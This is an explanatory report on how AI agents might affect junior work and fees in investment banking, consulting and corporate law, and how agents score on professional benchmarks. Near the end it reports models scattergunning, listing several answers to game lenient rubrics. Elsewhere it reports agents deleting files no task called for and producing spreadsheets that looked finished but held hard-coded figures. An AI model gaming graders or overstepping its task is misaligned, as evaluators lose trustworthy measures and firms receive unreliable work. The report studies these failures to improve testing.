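# Economic effects of AI agents in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law

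## The work of junior bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers, and how their firms earn money

Investment banks, management consultancies and corporate law firms sell expert work to companies, governments and investment funds. Investment banks advise on buying and selling companies and help clients raise money by issuing shares and debt. Management consultancies advise executives on strategy, costs and organisation. Corporate law firms write and negotiate the contracts for a deal and investigate what the client is about to buy. All three hire graduates to gather information, do calculations and draft documents, and promote a minority of them into the small group of seniors who win clients and are responsible for the advice.

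An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using files and software, without a person directing each step. Researchers now test agents on the kinds of task that firms give to junior bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers, from spreadsheet models to contract reviews. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) tested eight agents on 480 such tasks, and the best fully completed 24 per cent in a single attempt. How reliable agents would affect junior jobs and the price of advice depends a good deal on how these firms divide their work and charge for it.

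### A valuation, a market-entry study and a due-diligence review

Junior work in a bank often starts with someone else's idea for a deal. *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) collects 100 assignments that bankers modelled on jobs they had done. In one, a managing director wants to propose that Raytheon, the American defence company, buy General Dynamics, and asks for a pitch deck, the set of slides a bank uses to try to win a client's business. A vice president turns the request into instructions, and an analyst builds a spreadsheet to show whether the purchase would raise or lower Raytheon's earnings per share. The banker who solved the assignment added the two companies' yearly profits ($10.8 billion in total), subtracted $1.2 billion for interest on new debt and other effects of the deal, and divided the result by the increased number of shares. Earnings per share came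 to $5.56, against $4.85 for Raytheon alone.

A pitch usually needs a valuation too. Another assignment in the collection asks for a discounted cash flow analysis of Uber. This is a forecast of the cash the business will produce each year, with later years discounted because later money is worth less. The instructions set the discount rate at 12 per cent a year and assume that Uber is worth fifteen times its annual operating earnings at the end of 2031. The reference answer is about $84.5 billion, of which about $14 billion comes from the seven years of forecast cash and the other $70 billion from the assumed value at the end. Most of the result therefore depends on a multiple that a senior banker can set in one sentence, while the analyst spends hours on the rest. Bankers needed five hours on average for an assignment in the collection, and up to 21.

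The CFA Institute, a professional body for finance, counts analysts and associates as junior bankers and everyone from vice president to managing director as senior. Associates still build spreadsheets and slides, but according to The Muse's careers guide *The 6 Types of Investment Banking Jobs* (2024), they may also check the analysts' work and meet clients.

For consulting, Vidgen and colleagues had experienced professionals act out whole projects. In one, the fictional NorthPoint Strategy Partners advises a wellness company on which foreign markets to enter over five years. The team maps global demand, studies consumer trends, compares ways of entering each market and ranks the countries. The simulated projects took five to ten days. Real ones take one to six months, according to *How Do Management Consulting Teams Work*, an account by a consultant who used to manage such teams.

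A typical team in that account has one partner, one engagement manager and two or three associates or business analysts. The partner sells the project and looks after the senior client, but may have two to seven projects running and gives each client half a day to a day a week. The engagement manager decides which questions to answer and in what order, then hands them to the juniors, who collect and analyse the data. Every few days the team meets to discuss what the new numbers mean, and the plan may change. The writer's rule of thumb is that 70 per cent of consulting is finding out which problem the client really has, which is a reason to be careful about tests that state the problem in advance.

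The firms' own job descriptions are similar. In McKinsey's *Authorized Federal Supply Schedule FSS Price List* (2024), written for US government buyers, a business analyst needs a bachelor's degree and one year of experience, gathers information and helps to build models. An engagement manager needs five years of experience and runs the team day to day. A senior partner needs fifteen and leads the client relationship. BCG's *Authorized Federal Supply Schedule (FSS) Price List* (2024) adds a middle step, in which senior consultants make a first review of junior colleagues' analysis. McKinsey also writes that its business analysts lead parts of a project independently. Both are sales documents and probably overstate the juniors' role a little.

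In legal due diligence, lawyers investigate a company before their client buys it. The target company puts its contracts and records in an online data room, and the buyer's lawyers review them. According to Texas Law's *Mergers & Acquisitions*, a careers page for law students, juniors can expect to summarise contracts, draft minor closing documents and keep the list of open issues. According to *Eight Principles of Effective and Strategic M&A Legal Due Diligence* (2025), by the New York law firm Debevoise, an experienced lawyer coordinates the review, checks the juniors' findings and takes primary responsibility for the report. The team sets thresholds below which a contract is too small to matter, and it may only sample large groups of similar contracts. Debevoise wants experienced dealmakers to help write the executive summary, which it considers the hardest part.

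A junior associate might find that the target's largest customer may cancel its contract if the company changes owner. The finding has little value until it reaches the lawyers negotiating the purchase agreement, who can then demand the customer's consent before closing or help the client argue for a lower price. The work of revising contracts is also divided by seniority. In Hotshot's *Private M&A Deal*, a training simulation for law firms, junior associates review the target's contracts and revise a non-disclosure agreement, while midlevel associates revise the purchase agreement. Partners advise the client's board and lead the negotiation.

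### Where the working week goes

Professionals spend only part of their time producing documents and analysis. Before building their test projects, Vidgen and colleagues surveyed 227 people: 58 financial and investment analysts, 77 management consultants and 92 lawyers. Respondents spent 47.4 per cent of their time on core activities, meaning the substantive work of their profession.

| Share of working time | Financial analysts | Consultants | Lawyers | All |
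|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core activities | 47.2% | 43.5% | 50.0% | 47.4% |
| Meetings | 14.7% | 18.7% | 10.2% | 14.3% |
| Communications | 13.5% | 14.7% | 12.8% | 13.5% |
| Administration | 10.4% | 10.1% | 11.1% | 10.5% |
| Learning | 8.3% | 7.1% | 11.4% | 9.2% |
| Non-productive time | 6.0% | 5.9% | 4.5% | 5.1% |

The financial analysts spent the largest share of their core time on financial modelling (23.5 per cent), the consultants on quantitative data analysis (17.8 per cent) and the lawyers on research (24.9 per cent). Some core work is not desk work. The consultants and lawyers each spent about a tenth of their core time on contact with customers, and the consultants spent another 8 per cent reviewing and advising staff.

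These shares limit how much time an agent can save by automating any one skill. Financial modelling is 23.5 per cent of 47.2 per cent, or about 11 per cent of a financial analyst's week. An agent that did all of it perfectly and needed no checking would free about half a day in a five-day week.

These figures describe juniors poorly, though, because the respondents estimated their own time and had 10.8 years of experience on average. Lau and colleagues asked a similar question of 129 current and former bankers, about three quarters of whom were analysts. This group reported spending more than half of the week on deal execution and pitch preparation. The two surveys use different categories, so their results can't be compared directly, but a second-year analyst probably spends more of the week producing things than somebody with ten years of experience.

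### Success fees, project fees and billable hours

Banks that advise on deals charge mostly for success. PJT Partners, a New York investment bank, says in its *Form 10-K*, the annual report for 2025, that it earns its fees at milestones such as the closing of a transaction, and that in many cases it records no revenue until the deal closes. If no bidders appear, regulators refuse the deal or the client loses to a rival, the bank often earns much less than the work would justify. Fees do not depend on the hours worked. Moelis (2026), another advisory bank, attributed a 28 per cent rise in its adjusted revenue in 2025 to a higher average fee per completed transaction. When an analyst builds a merger model for a pitch, the bank therefore earns most of its money only if the client takes up the idea and the deal closes.

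Consultancies commonly agree a project fee in advance. A McKinsey senior partner told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the firm's federal contracts there paid a fixed price for the deliverables named in the contract, according to testimony on openparliament.ca. The US Air Force gave McKinsey a fixed-price order of up to $3,999,262 in July 2025, according to HigherGov, a database of government contracts. Public buyers have their own procurement rules, so these cases are weaker evidence of what private clients pay. Some firms also agree outcome-based fees, which depend on a measured result for the client, such as a cost saving.

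Corporate law firms have traditionally charged by the billable hour, an hour of work billed to a client at an agreed rate. Because clients negotiate discounts and dispute charges, and partners remove hours they think excessive before sending the invoice, firms also track the realised rate, the average amount they collect per billable hour.

Who gains first when work takes less time depends on the type of fee. If a job needs 100 hours instead of 200, a law firm billing by the hour loses half its revenue on that job unless it raises its rate, whereas a consultancy on a fixed fee keeps the whole fee until clients start asking for a lower one.

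### Leverage

A senior professional can sell only so many hours, so firms rely on leverage, the number of junior professionals per partner or managing director. Maister's *The Anatomy of a Consulting Firm* (2004) uses the traditional names for the three levels of staff: finders bring in business, minders manage projects and grinders do the analysis. Commoncog's *The Consulting Business Model* applies the same scheme to law firms and investment banks. Maister's central point is that partners earn much of their profit by hiring staff at a salary and billing them out at a multiple of it.

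In an invented example, a law partner has four associates, who each bill 1,800 hours a year at $600 an hour and are paid $400,000.

- The associates bring in 4 × 1,800 × $600 = $4.32 million.
- Their pay comes to 4 × $400,000 = $1.6 million.
- That leaves $2.72 million before other costs, such as offices, insurance and support staff.

The partner's own billing is additional. Each associate covers their pay after about 667 hours, and almost everything they bill after that is surplus. If the firm collects only $540 of every $600 billed, revenue falls by 10 per cent but the surplus falls by 16 per cent, to $2.29 million, because salaries do not change.

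Maister also breaks profit per partner into four factors: margin, rate, utilisation (how much of their time people bill) and leverage. With the invented figures, and counting only the associates' work, 63 per cent × $600 × 1,800 hours × 4 again gives $2.72 million. The breakdown is useful for analysing agents because they could change all four factors at once, in different directions.

Real ratios are harder to interpret because they count more than juniors. PJT Partners had 1,224 employees at the end of 2025, of whom 133 were partners, or about eight other people per partner, but those eight include middle ranks and support staff. A consulting partner running four projects, each with an engagement manager and two or three juniors, has a team of twelve to sixteen. Leverage also depends on the kind of problem. Maister compares familiar, well-specified work to a pharmacy, where a firm needs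 many juniors and good templates to keep costs low. He compares rare, novel work to brain surgery, where clients pay for the expert and juniors have little to do. Writing in 2004, he noticed that technology was letting junior staff carry out analyses that had once required senior experts. At least in that period, better tools gave juniors more work. Agents may instead take work away from them.

### Why firms employ juniors

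Junior jobs produce this year's models, slides and contract reviews, and they train the people who will be partners in ten or fifteen years. Maister likens the firm to a medieval workshop, in which the master repays the apprentice's labour with teaching. An engagement manager teaches an analyst by asking what the new numbers mean, already knowing the answer. Debevoise would have senior lawyers teach junior attorneys by working alongside them on live deals. *How AI could rewire the investment banking workflow*, an advertising feature for the financial data company LSEG, describes repetitive work as the long-standing training ground in banking.

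Junior jobs also help firms choose whom to promote. Maister writes that recruiters cannot tell in advance who will learn to manage projects and clients, so firms hire more juniors than they will need as seniors and see who does. Suppose the invented law firm does not grow, its associates stay eight years and its partners stay twenty. Over twenty years, its four associate posts employ ten people, one of whom replaces the partner. The other nine leave, many to work in-house as employees of clients, who have partly paid for their training through the firm's bills.

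Junior employees produce work while training to become managers, so the price of their work doesn't show the cost of training separately. A firm that gave the work to agents and stopped hiring juniors would see the saving within a year and a shortage of experienced managers perhaps five years later. It could try to hire managers from competitors, but that works only while the competitors keep training them.

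### From doing a task to changing a job

Economists use the word "exposure" for an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. High exposure does not mean that jobs will disappear. Even if an agent can do a task, it may not save anyone time, and any time saved may not change jobs or prices. Evidence about one of these points is often mistaken for evidence about another.

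Due diligence shows how they come apart. Suppose an agent summarises every contract in a data room correctly. That settles whether it can do the task. It saves time only if the coordinating lawyer, who must answer for the report, can rely on the summaries without rereading the contracts. Lau and colleagues are careful on this point about their own results, which they present as a proxy for readiness to delegate and not as a measure of economic outcomes. If the lawyer can rely on the summaries, productivity rises, productivity being the amount of output per hour of work. (Output is awkward to count here. A longer report is not obviously more of it.)

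Jobs and prices then depend on how clients respond. A productivity gain can raise or lower labour demand, which is the amount of work that employers want to buy from people at a given wage. Lawyers now read only a sample of similar contracts because reading all of them costs too much, so a client might have every contract read if review became cheaper. Price elasticity of demand measures this response as the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one per cent. If each review takes 20 per cent fewer hours and costs the client 20 per cent less, clients would have to buy 25 per cent more reviews to keep the lawyers' total hours unchanged, an elasticity of 1.25. If they buy only 10 per cent more, total hours fall by 12 per cent.

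That calculation assumes that the price depends on the hours worked. A bank that charges for a completed deal need not lower its fee when its analysts finish sooner. It can use the spare hours for more pitches or hire fewer analysts the next year.

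## How AI agents score on simulated banking, consulting and legal projects

AI agents can save analysts time only if they do the work correctly. Researchers measure how often they do so using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking the results. APEX-Agents, a benchmark built by Vidgen and colleagues, covers banking, consulting and corporate law. The best score on it rose from 24 per cent in January 2026 to 84 per cent in November. On a legal benchmark with larger assignments and much longer marking lists, the best agent in November passed about 27 per cent of the tasks. Most of the gap comes from differences in how the two tests work.

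### Building APEX-Agents

Vidgen and colleagues work at Mercor, a company that hires professionals to write test and training material for AI developers. In each simulated project, one expert played the client and others took roles such as partner or analyst. They sent emails, did research and produced the spreadsheets, reports and slides that a client would receive. The files and messages from each project became a "world", a simulated workplace with 166 files on average. Of the 33 worlds, 10 are in banking, 11 in consulting and 12 in law. Agents can use nine applications, including mail, chat, spreadsheets and a tool for running code, but they can't search the web.

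The experts then wrote 480 tasks, 160 for each profession, that an agent could complete using the files in a world. They estimated that a professional would need 1.8 hours per task on average, ranging from 1.4 hours in banking to 2.4 in law. To check these estimates, other experts did 96 of the tasks from scratch and took 1.37 hours on average, compared with an estimate of 1.70 for those tasks.

In 422 of the 480 tasks, the agent only has to write a short message. In the other 58, it must create or edit a spreadsheet, document or presentation. One banking task is to calculate the price-earnings ratio of Kenvue, a consumer health company, to two decimal places. The agent has to find the share price implied by one spreadsheet and divide it by the earnings per share in another. Many tasks have more steps, and Vidgen and colleagues chose this example because it is short. Sensitivity analyses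 and discounted cash flow models make up more than half of the banking tasks, and legal research is the largest group in law. Only 5 of the 160 consulting tasks require a strategy recommendation.

Each task has a rubric of pass-or-fail criteria, about four on average. The experts included only criteria that a complete answer has to meet. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, grades the agent's answer on each criterion separately. It agreed with human experts on 98.5 per cent of a sample of 747 decisions.

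While writing the tasks, the experts tried them on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro and revised them to make them harder. That may have lowered those three models' scores slightly compared with those of newer models.

### One attempt and eight attempts

Vidgen and colleagues ran eight agents on every task eight times, which makes 30,720 runs. They then counted passes in three ways.

- Pass@1 is the share of tasks on which an agent meets every criterion in a single attempt. They averaged over the eight attempts to estimate it.
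- Pass@8 is the share of tasks that the agent passes at least once in eight attempts.
- Pass^8 is the share that it passes on all eight.

They also reported a mean score, called criterion accuracy, which is the average share of each task's criteria that an agent met. Partly correct work counts toward this score.

| Agent, January 2026 | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass^8 | Criterion accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
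| Gemini 3 Flash | 24.0% | 36.7% | 13.4% | 39.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.0% | 40.0% | 11.0% | 38.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.4% | 34.0% | 8.8% | 34.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.4% | 37.3% | 6.5% | 34.1% |
| GPT-5 | 18.3% | 31.0% | 7.7% | 32.9% |
| Grok 4 | 15.2% | 32.9% | 4.7% | 30.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.7% | 11.5% | 1.2% | 14.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 4.0% | 14.4% | 0.3% | 11.5% |

Gemini 3 Flash's failures were concentrated on certain tasks. Over eight attempts, it passed 36.7 per cent of the tasks at least once and 13.4 per cent every time. It therefore failed about 63 per cent of them on every attempt, and its results varied on the remaining 23 per cent. If each attempt at any task had had the same 24 per cent chance of passing, it would have passed about 89 per cent of the tasks at least once and almost none every time.

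The tasks in that last group are awkward for a firm. It can plan around an agent that always fails at merger models, but an agent that gets the same model right one day and wrong the next needs checking every time. Pass@8 therefore overstates an agent's usefulness unless somebody can easily pick out the good attempt. Pass^8 is closer to what a vice president means by a reliable analyst.

Agents also scored lower when they had to produce a file, by 4.9 points for Gemini 3 Flash and 7.2 for GPT-5.2. This matters because firms deliver files. In 36 runs, an agent deleted files although no task called for it.

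### From 24 to 84 per cent

The best score roughly doubled within a few months. Mercor's undated announcement, *Gemini 3.5 Flash tops all APEX-Agents leaderboards*, gives a Pass@1 of 49.6 per cent for the model, which was available by late May.

Mercor then changed the test. In *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (8 September 2026), Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues describe three audits in which experts kept 80 tasks per profession, 240 in all, and made sure that each had a single correct answer. Where an instruction had been ambiguous, they added the missing information to the simulated project's emails, spreadsheets and documents. An agent can now learn which convention the team uses by reading its correspondence, much as a new analyst would. Mercor also stopped giving credit when an agent offers several figures and one of them is right.

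Claude Fable 5.1 led the new version with a Pass@1 of 68.6 per cent. GPT-6 Astra was the most consistent model, passing 56.3 per cent of the tasks on all four attempts. Some models lost points because they didn't look for the missing information. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the emails and messages in 93 per cent of its runs, while Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in about 15 per cent, even though they had been told that useful information might be there.

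By November, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 84.2 per cent, according to Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*. Gemini 4 Argon followed with 82.4 and Claude Fable 5.2 with 80.1. The margins of error are more than four points either way, so the order of these three is uncertain.

Mercor is inconsistent about which measure these scores use. The FAQ in Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* gives the mean score as the main metric, which would make 84 per cent much less impressive. *Benchmarking methodology* lists both the mean score and Pass@1. But a chart labelled Pass@1 in Mercor's *APEX newsletter* gives 82.4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon and 68.6 per cent for Fable 5.1, and Bennett and colleagues announced the second figure as a Pass@1 score. The November scores are therefore almost certainly Pass@1 too.

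Better models account for most of the 60-point rise, but Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that the clearer tasks also raised scores overall. The best score rose from 24.0 to 49.6 per cent on the original tasks and from 68.6 to 84.2 per cent on version 1.1. These gains total about 41 points. The other 19 points, between Gemini 3.5 Flash and Fable 5.1, reflect both a newer model and a revised test, and the published scores don't show how much each contributed.

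Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, runs the benchmark separately as the *APEX-Agents-AA Benchmark*. Gemini 3.5 Flash has a Pass@1 of 47.1 per cent there, close to Mercor's figure for the same model. Qwen4 Max leads with 59.1 per cent, and none of the Gemini 4 models is in the top three. Figures of 59 per cent and 84 per cent for the best agent on APEX-Agents probably come from different leaderboards.

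The order of the professions has changed as well.

| Best Pass@1 by profession | January 2026, version 1.0 | November 2026, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Investment banking | 27.3% (GPT-5 and GPT-5.2) | 86.9% (Gemini 4 Carbon) |
| Management consulting | 22.7% (GPT-5.2) | 95.3% (Gemini 4 Neon) |
| Corporate law | 25.9% (Gemini 3 Flash) | 76.7% (Gemini 4 Argon) |

Consulting's best score used to be the lowest of the three fields and is now the highest, while law's is now the lowest. Possible reasons are that the original law tasks were the longest and that the tasks in each field require different kinds of answer. According to Mercor's *APEX-Agents 1.1*, the description that accompanies the test files, only 4 of the 80 consulting tasks require a file, compared with 20 in banking and 10 in law. A consulting score of 95 per cent therefore means that an agent can nearly always extract the right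 analysis from a finished project's documents. Consultants do a lot of this work, but in these tasks the experts had already decided which questions were worth asking.

### Complete banking assignments

Lau and colleagues designed BankerToolBench partly because the bankers they worked with thought that tests like APEX-Agents had overly simple tasks and incomplete rubrics. In BankerToolBench, an agent often has to deliver several files that agree with one another, such as a spreadsheet model and the slides that present its results. The agent can look up market data and company filings, as an analyst would.

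The rubrics are far longer, with about 150 criteria per assignment, each weighted from 1 (nice to have) to 10 (critical). An agent's score is the weighted share of criteria it meets. An AI grader marks the work, and it agreed with human bankers on 88.2 per cent of criteria, while the bankers agreed with each other on 84.6 per cent.

A weighted score is hard to interpret on its own, so Lau and colleagues also asked bankers to rate, without the rubrics, how close each piece of the agents' output was to something they would send to their vice president or managing director. The bankers rated none of it as ready to send without changes. According to The Decoder's *500 investment bankers review AI outputs and find none ready*, they thought 13 per cent needed light edits, 19 per cent moderate edits and 41 per cent major rework, and that 27 per cent was unusable. Even so, 69 per cent of the bankers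 said they would build on the agent's version.

Lau and colleagues counted the top two ratings as acceptable, found the rubric score that best matched them, and used it as the pass mark for every agent. GPT-5.4 did best, producing acceptable work on 16 per cent of assignments in a single attempt, on 23 per cent in at least one of three attempts, and on 13 per cent in all three. "Acceptable" here means close to ready to send, which is a softer standard than Pass@1 on APEX-Agents. GPT-5.4 met every critical criterion on 2 per cent of assignments.

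Many of the errors were basic. One agent added $75 million of cost savings to a merged company's revenue instead of subtracting them from its costs. Another gave the same company's revenue as $189.5 billion on one slide and $201.0 billion on the next. Claude Opus 4.6 made spreadsheets that looked finished but contained typed-in numbers where there should have been formulas, so changing the purchase price would not update the other figures. The Decoder describes an analysis of GPT-5.4's failures in which 41 per cent were faults in code or formulas, 27 per cent were mistakes in business logic, and 13 per cent were figures that the agent had invented.

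These results date from April 2026, and the tested models are now several releases old. Today's leading agents would very likely do better, but it is hard to estimate how much better from APEX-Agents, because progress on short answers may not carry over to producing a set of files graded on 150 criteria.

### Legal documents and legal research

Harvey, a company that develops AI agents for legal work, released a benchmark on 6 May 2026. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes tasks that imitate a partner handing work to an associate. The agent receives an instruction, which averages fifty words, and the client's files, some of them irrelevant. It has to produce a document that a partner could review. The first release had 1,250 tasks in 24 areas of law and more than 75,000 grading criteria, or about 60 per task.

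One task concerns the fictional sale of Crestview Software Solutions for $458 million. The agent must search the data room for every contract that a change of owner would affect, assess the risk to the deal and draft a memo for the deal team and the board. The rubric has 57 criteria covering nine legal problems that the task's creators planted in the files. Some are simple, such as noticing that an exclusive licence stops being exclusive after the sale. Others involve adding up the total financial exposure or reconciling contracts that define a change of control differently.

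An agent passes a task only if it meets every criterion. Grupen and colleagues defend this rule by arguing that a report with eight of the ten risks is incomplete, since a missing risk could change the terms of the deal. The rule also makes passing much harder than on APEX-Agents, where a rubric has four criteria.

Harvey published the first scores on its Legal Agent Benchmark on 26 May, in *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (2026). The best was 7.1 per cent, from Claude Opus 4.7, according to Blockchain News (2026). In August, Claude Opus 5 had the best score in Mercor's own run, 17.8 per cent, according to Mercor's *Harvey LAB*. Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, put the best score in an October test by Vals AI, another benchmarking company, at about a quarter. By November, Gemini 4 Argon had scored 27.4 per cent in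 Mercor's run and 27.08 per cent in Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), dated 19 November.

These scores come from different organisations with different tasks and judges, so they aren't strictly comparable. Mercor also ran some of the models from Harvey's May test, which provides a rough check. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 8.7 per cent in Mercor's test and 7.1 per cent in Harvey's, while Gemini 3.5 Flash passed 0.7 per cent and 0.8 per cent. Differences that small can't account for a rise from 7 to 27 per cent, so most of the rise probably reflects better models. The Vals AI scores for October and November are harder to compare, because Harvey removed 17 unsolvable criteria in between and Vals AI reran every model.

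The agents' answers are much more complete than their pass rates suggest. In the Vals AI test, Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3 per cent of the criteria but fully passed only 27 per cent of the tasks.

Scores are even lower under stricter grading. In Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, an agent gets no credit for a document that contains a material hallucination (a false statement that would mislead a reader on an important point). Astra for Law 6.2, an OpenAI product with a built-in legal search index, had the best score in early December, 20.8 per cent. OpenAI's general model GPT-6.2 Astra came second with 15.0 per cent.

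A model's rank on one benchmark is a poor guide to its rank on another. Gemini 4 Carbon led APEX-Agents in November with 84.2 per cent but passed 17.5 per cent of the tasks in the Vals AI test. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 80.1 per cent on APEX-Agents and 5.0 per cent on the Vals AI test, where it ranked behind many smaller and cheaper models. A law firm choosing an agent by its APEX-Agents score could easily pick the wrong one for long documents.

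RedlineBench, by the legal AI company Crosby and the data company micro1, tests another part of an associate's work, marking up the other side's draft contract. It has 140 tasks from three simulated negotiations, and the agent returns a Word document with tracked changes and comments. The best score in Mercor's November list was 49.5 per cent, from Grok 4.7. This average includes partial credit, so it is low compared with the 96 per cent of criteria that the best agents meet on Harvey's tasks. Negotiation, where the right edit depends on what the client cares about, may be harder for agents than finding clauses, but the two rubrics are too different to be sure.

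*Legal Research Bench* (2026), by Drozdov, Chen and colleagues at Vals AI, tests agents on 413 questions about US law, written and reviewed by 15 practising attorneys. Agents answer them using web search and a database of court opinions. An answer passes only if it meets all its criteria, about nine on average, and every source it cites is real and supports the claim. Of thirteen models released between February and June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with 42.9 per cent of answers fully correct and 85.4 per cent of the weighted criteria met.

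Most of that score depended on search tools. Without them, the same model scored 8.7 per cent. All the models did worse on questions that required the agent to reconcile several authorities, some of them in conflict. The average pass rate was 20.4 per cent on those questions and 29.9 per cent on the others. The best score on the benchmark's public leaderboard rose from 48 per cent in July to 55 per cent in October.

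### GDPval and the comparison with human work

OpenAI designed GDPval, released in autumn 2025, to compare an agent's work directly with a professional's on the same task, which none of the benchmarks above does. It covers 44 occupations, including lawyers and financial and investment analysts, but not management consultants or, as Lau and colleagues point out, investment bankers. Its finance tasks take about seven hours on average, longer than those in BankerToolBench, but each has a single output.

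In OpenAI's method, experienced professionals compare a model's work with a human expert's on the same task, without knowing which is which, and choose the better one. In the first results, the best model's work matched or beat the expert's in just under half of the comparisons. By spring 2026 OpenAI reported 83 per cent for GPT-5.4. These figures combine all 44 occupations, so they are only a rough guide to how well models do the work of lawyers and analysts.

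The bankers in Lau and colleagues' study found GPT-5.4's work acceptable 16 per cent of the time. This is compatible with the model's GDPval result because GDPval graders choose between two finished pieces of work, and the human's may also have faults, while the bankers decided whether they would put their own names to the agent's work.

More recent GDPval scores often don't compare models with humans. Claude Opus 5.5 leads Mercor's November list with 88.3 per cent, but according to Mercor's methodology this is the average mark given by a model acting as judge. When Mercor added 132 new tasks of its own, the best score on the extended set was 76.4 per cent. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes another version, which ranks models against each other on a scale anchored to one AI model.

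### The scores side by side

In the table below, the first and latest GDPval scores use different measures, and Harvey's first and latest scores come from different organisations. The table gives only the April result for BankerToolBench.

| Benchmark | Time a professional needs | Scoring rule | First best score | Latest best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents | 1.8 hours (estimate) | Every criterion met, about 4 per task | 24.0% (January 2026, version 1.0) | 84.2% (November 2026, version 1.1) |
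| BankerToolBench | 5 hours, up to 21 | Rubric score high enough that bankers would need to make only light edits | 16% (April 2026) | – |
| Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark | No estimate | Every criterion met, about 60 per task | 7.1% (May 2026, Harvey) | 27.4% (November 2026, Mercor) |
| Legal Research Bench | No estimate | Every criterion met and every source valid | 42.9% (models released by June 2026) | 55% (October 2026) |
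| GDPval | About 7 hours (finance tasks) | First: at least as good as an expert's work. Latest: average mark from a model judge | Just under 50% (2025) | 88.3% (November 2026, Mercor) |

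## What the benchmark scores leave out

In November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon passed 84 per cent of the tasks on APEX-Agents. This doesn't mean the agent could do 84 per cent of an analyst's job, or any one part of it unaided, because the score depends on which tasks the benchmark's makers chose, what the agent could see and how a judge marked the answers. Most of these choices make agents look more capable than they would be inside a firm, but a few have the opposite effect.

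### One prompt and no colleagues

In February 2026, the research group Epoch AI reviewed three benchmarks of paid work in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us* (Brand and Burnham, 2026). The best scores at the time were 30 per cent on APEX-Agents, 74 per cent on GDPval and 4 per cent on the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 real freelance projects such as product animations and interior designs.

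In all three benchmarks, the agent gets one written prompt, works alone and hands in one set of results. It can't ask what the client meant, and nobody comments on a first draft. Consulting in particular works differently, since the team meets every few days and may change the plan. A host of Justified Posteriors, a podcast about the economics of AI, argued that much knowledge work is social coordination, which an agent doesn't take over by writing the report. That seems truer of engagement managers than of analysts who spend long hours on spreadsheets.

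The prompts are also unusually complete. GDPval supplies only the information that a task requires. APEX-Agents adds duplicate files and half-finished work on other projects, which Brand and Burnham think probably makes it more realistic. But none of the three benchmarks includes what employees know about their own firm, such as its policies and strategy. Their makers also removed confidential and personal information from the data, which may have simplified it.

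Some newer benchmarks test what agents do when the client asks an incomplete question. In an example from Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), which covers tax work, a woman asks whether she should sell her flat in October 2026 or January 2027. The agent correctly tells her that either date would qualify for a tax break on up to $250,000 of profit. It doesn't warn her that she will stop qualifying around the end of August 2027, which would matter if the sale were delayed. The agent would get full marks under a rubric that covered only her question.

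Mercor's experts used language models to make the APEX-Agents tasks harder, which probably makes the scores too low. Brand and Burnham were also concerned that they couldn't tell how unrepresentative this had made the tasks. An analyst's week includes plenty of easy requests, so agents might well pass a larger share of a random sample of short requests than of the benchmark tasks.

They concluded that even near-perfect scores would not mean that agents could replace these professionals. People would do less of the work by hand and spend more time planning, delegating and checking, much as programmers had begun to do with coding agents. In February, the best score on APEX-Agents was 30 per cent. Agents now score 95 per cent on the consulting tasks, so scores are already near-perfect on at least one part of the test.

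### The software around the model

An agent consists of a model and the software that lets it open files and run code. Poor software can make a model look less capable than it is. Brand and Burnham suspected this happened in APEX-Agents, which gave models 79 tools to manage. Many of these were wrappers around common Python packages that the models probably knew how to use directly.

*Is Bash All You Need* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea on all 480 original tasks, comparing a fixed menu of 20 tools with a shell, a command line where the model can run any code it writes. Claude Opus 4.8 fully passed 24.2 per cent of the tasks with the menu and 30.0 per cent with the shell. GPT-5.5 fully passed 23.3 per cent with the menu and 28.3 per cent with the shell. For Opus 4.8, the shell also cost less, at $0.48 per task compared with $0.73 for the menu.

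A gain of five or six points could easily change the order of a leaderboard, but it is a small part of the rise from 24 to 84 per cent. The average gain was more than 20 points on a benchmark that simulates a software company. Mak and colleagues suggest that a shell may help more with coding and moving between applications than with professional reasoning.

Even with the shell, Opus 4.8 only matched the 30 per cent that the older Opus 4.6 had scored by February. This may be because Mak and colleagues ran Opus 4.8 at its default reasoning level and adapted Mercor's judge. Such differences are a good reason not to compare scores from different set-ups.

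Mercor has since improved its own software. For version 1.1, Bennett and colleagues searched 26,302 recorded runs for software packages that models tried to use, and installed those that came up at least 25 times. Some of the increase in scores between the two versions may therefore come from better tools.

### Several answers at once

In early July 2026, Mercor discovered that models were raising their scores by giving more than one answer, which Bennett and colleagues call scattergunning. The rubrics gave credit for the right figure and didn't penalize wrong figures beside it. An agent could therefore pass by reporting both the mean and the median of a set of valuations instead of choosing between them.

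A careful analyst may reasonably hedge by showing both cases when the instructions are ambiguous and nobody can clarify them. But a vice president who asks for one number usually wants the analyst to choose it, and an agent that lists three has not made that choice, which is the hardest part of the task.

The original judge could match human experts on nearly every decision and still reward hedging, because the fault was in the rubrics it applied.

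Mercor removed or withheld the scores of models that did this, and then made three changes in version 1.1:

1. Experts revised the tasks so that each had a single correct answer.
2. A new judge gives no credit for a criterion on which the agent offers several answers.
3. The agent's instructions define scattergunning and warn that it earns a zero.

To build the judge, Mercor's researchers labelled 1,407 criteria by hand and kept 354 aside for testing. On those 354, the new judge caught far more hedged answers than an ordinary judge and was more accurate than the average human grader on a panel of three. But the share of correct answers wrongly failed also rose, from 5.3 to 8.0 per cent.

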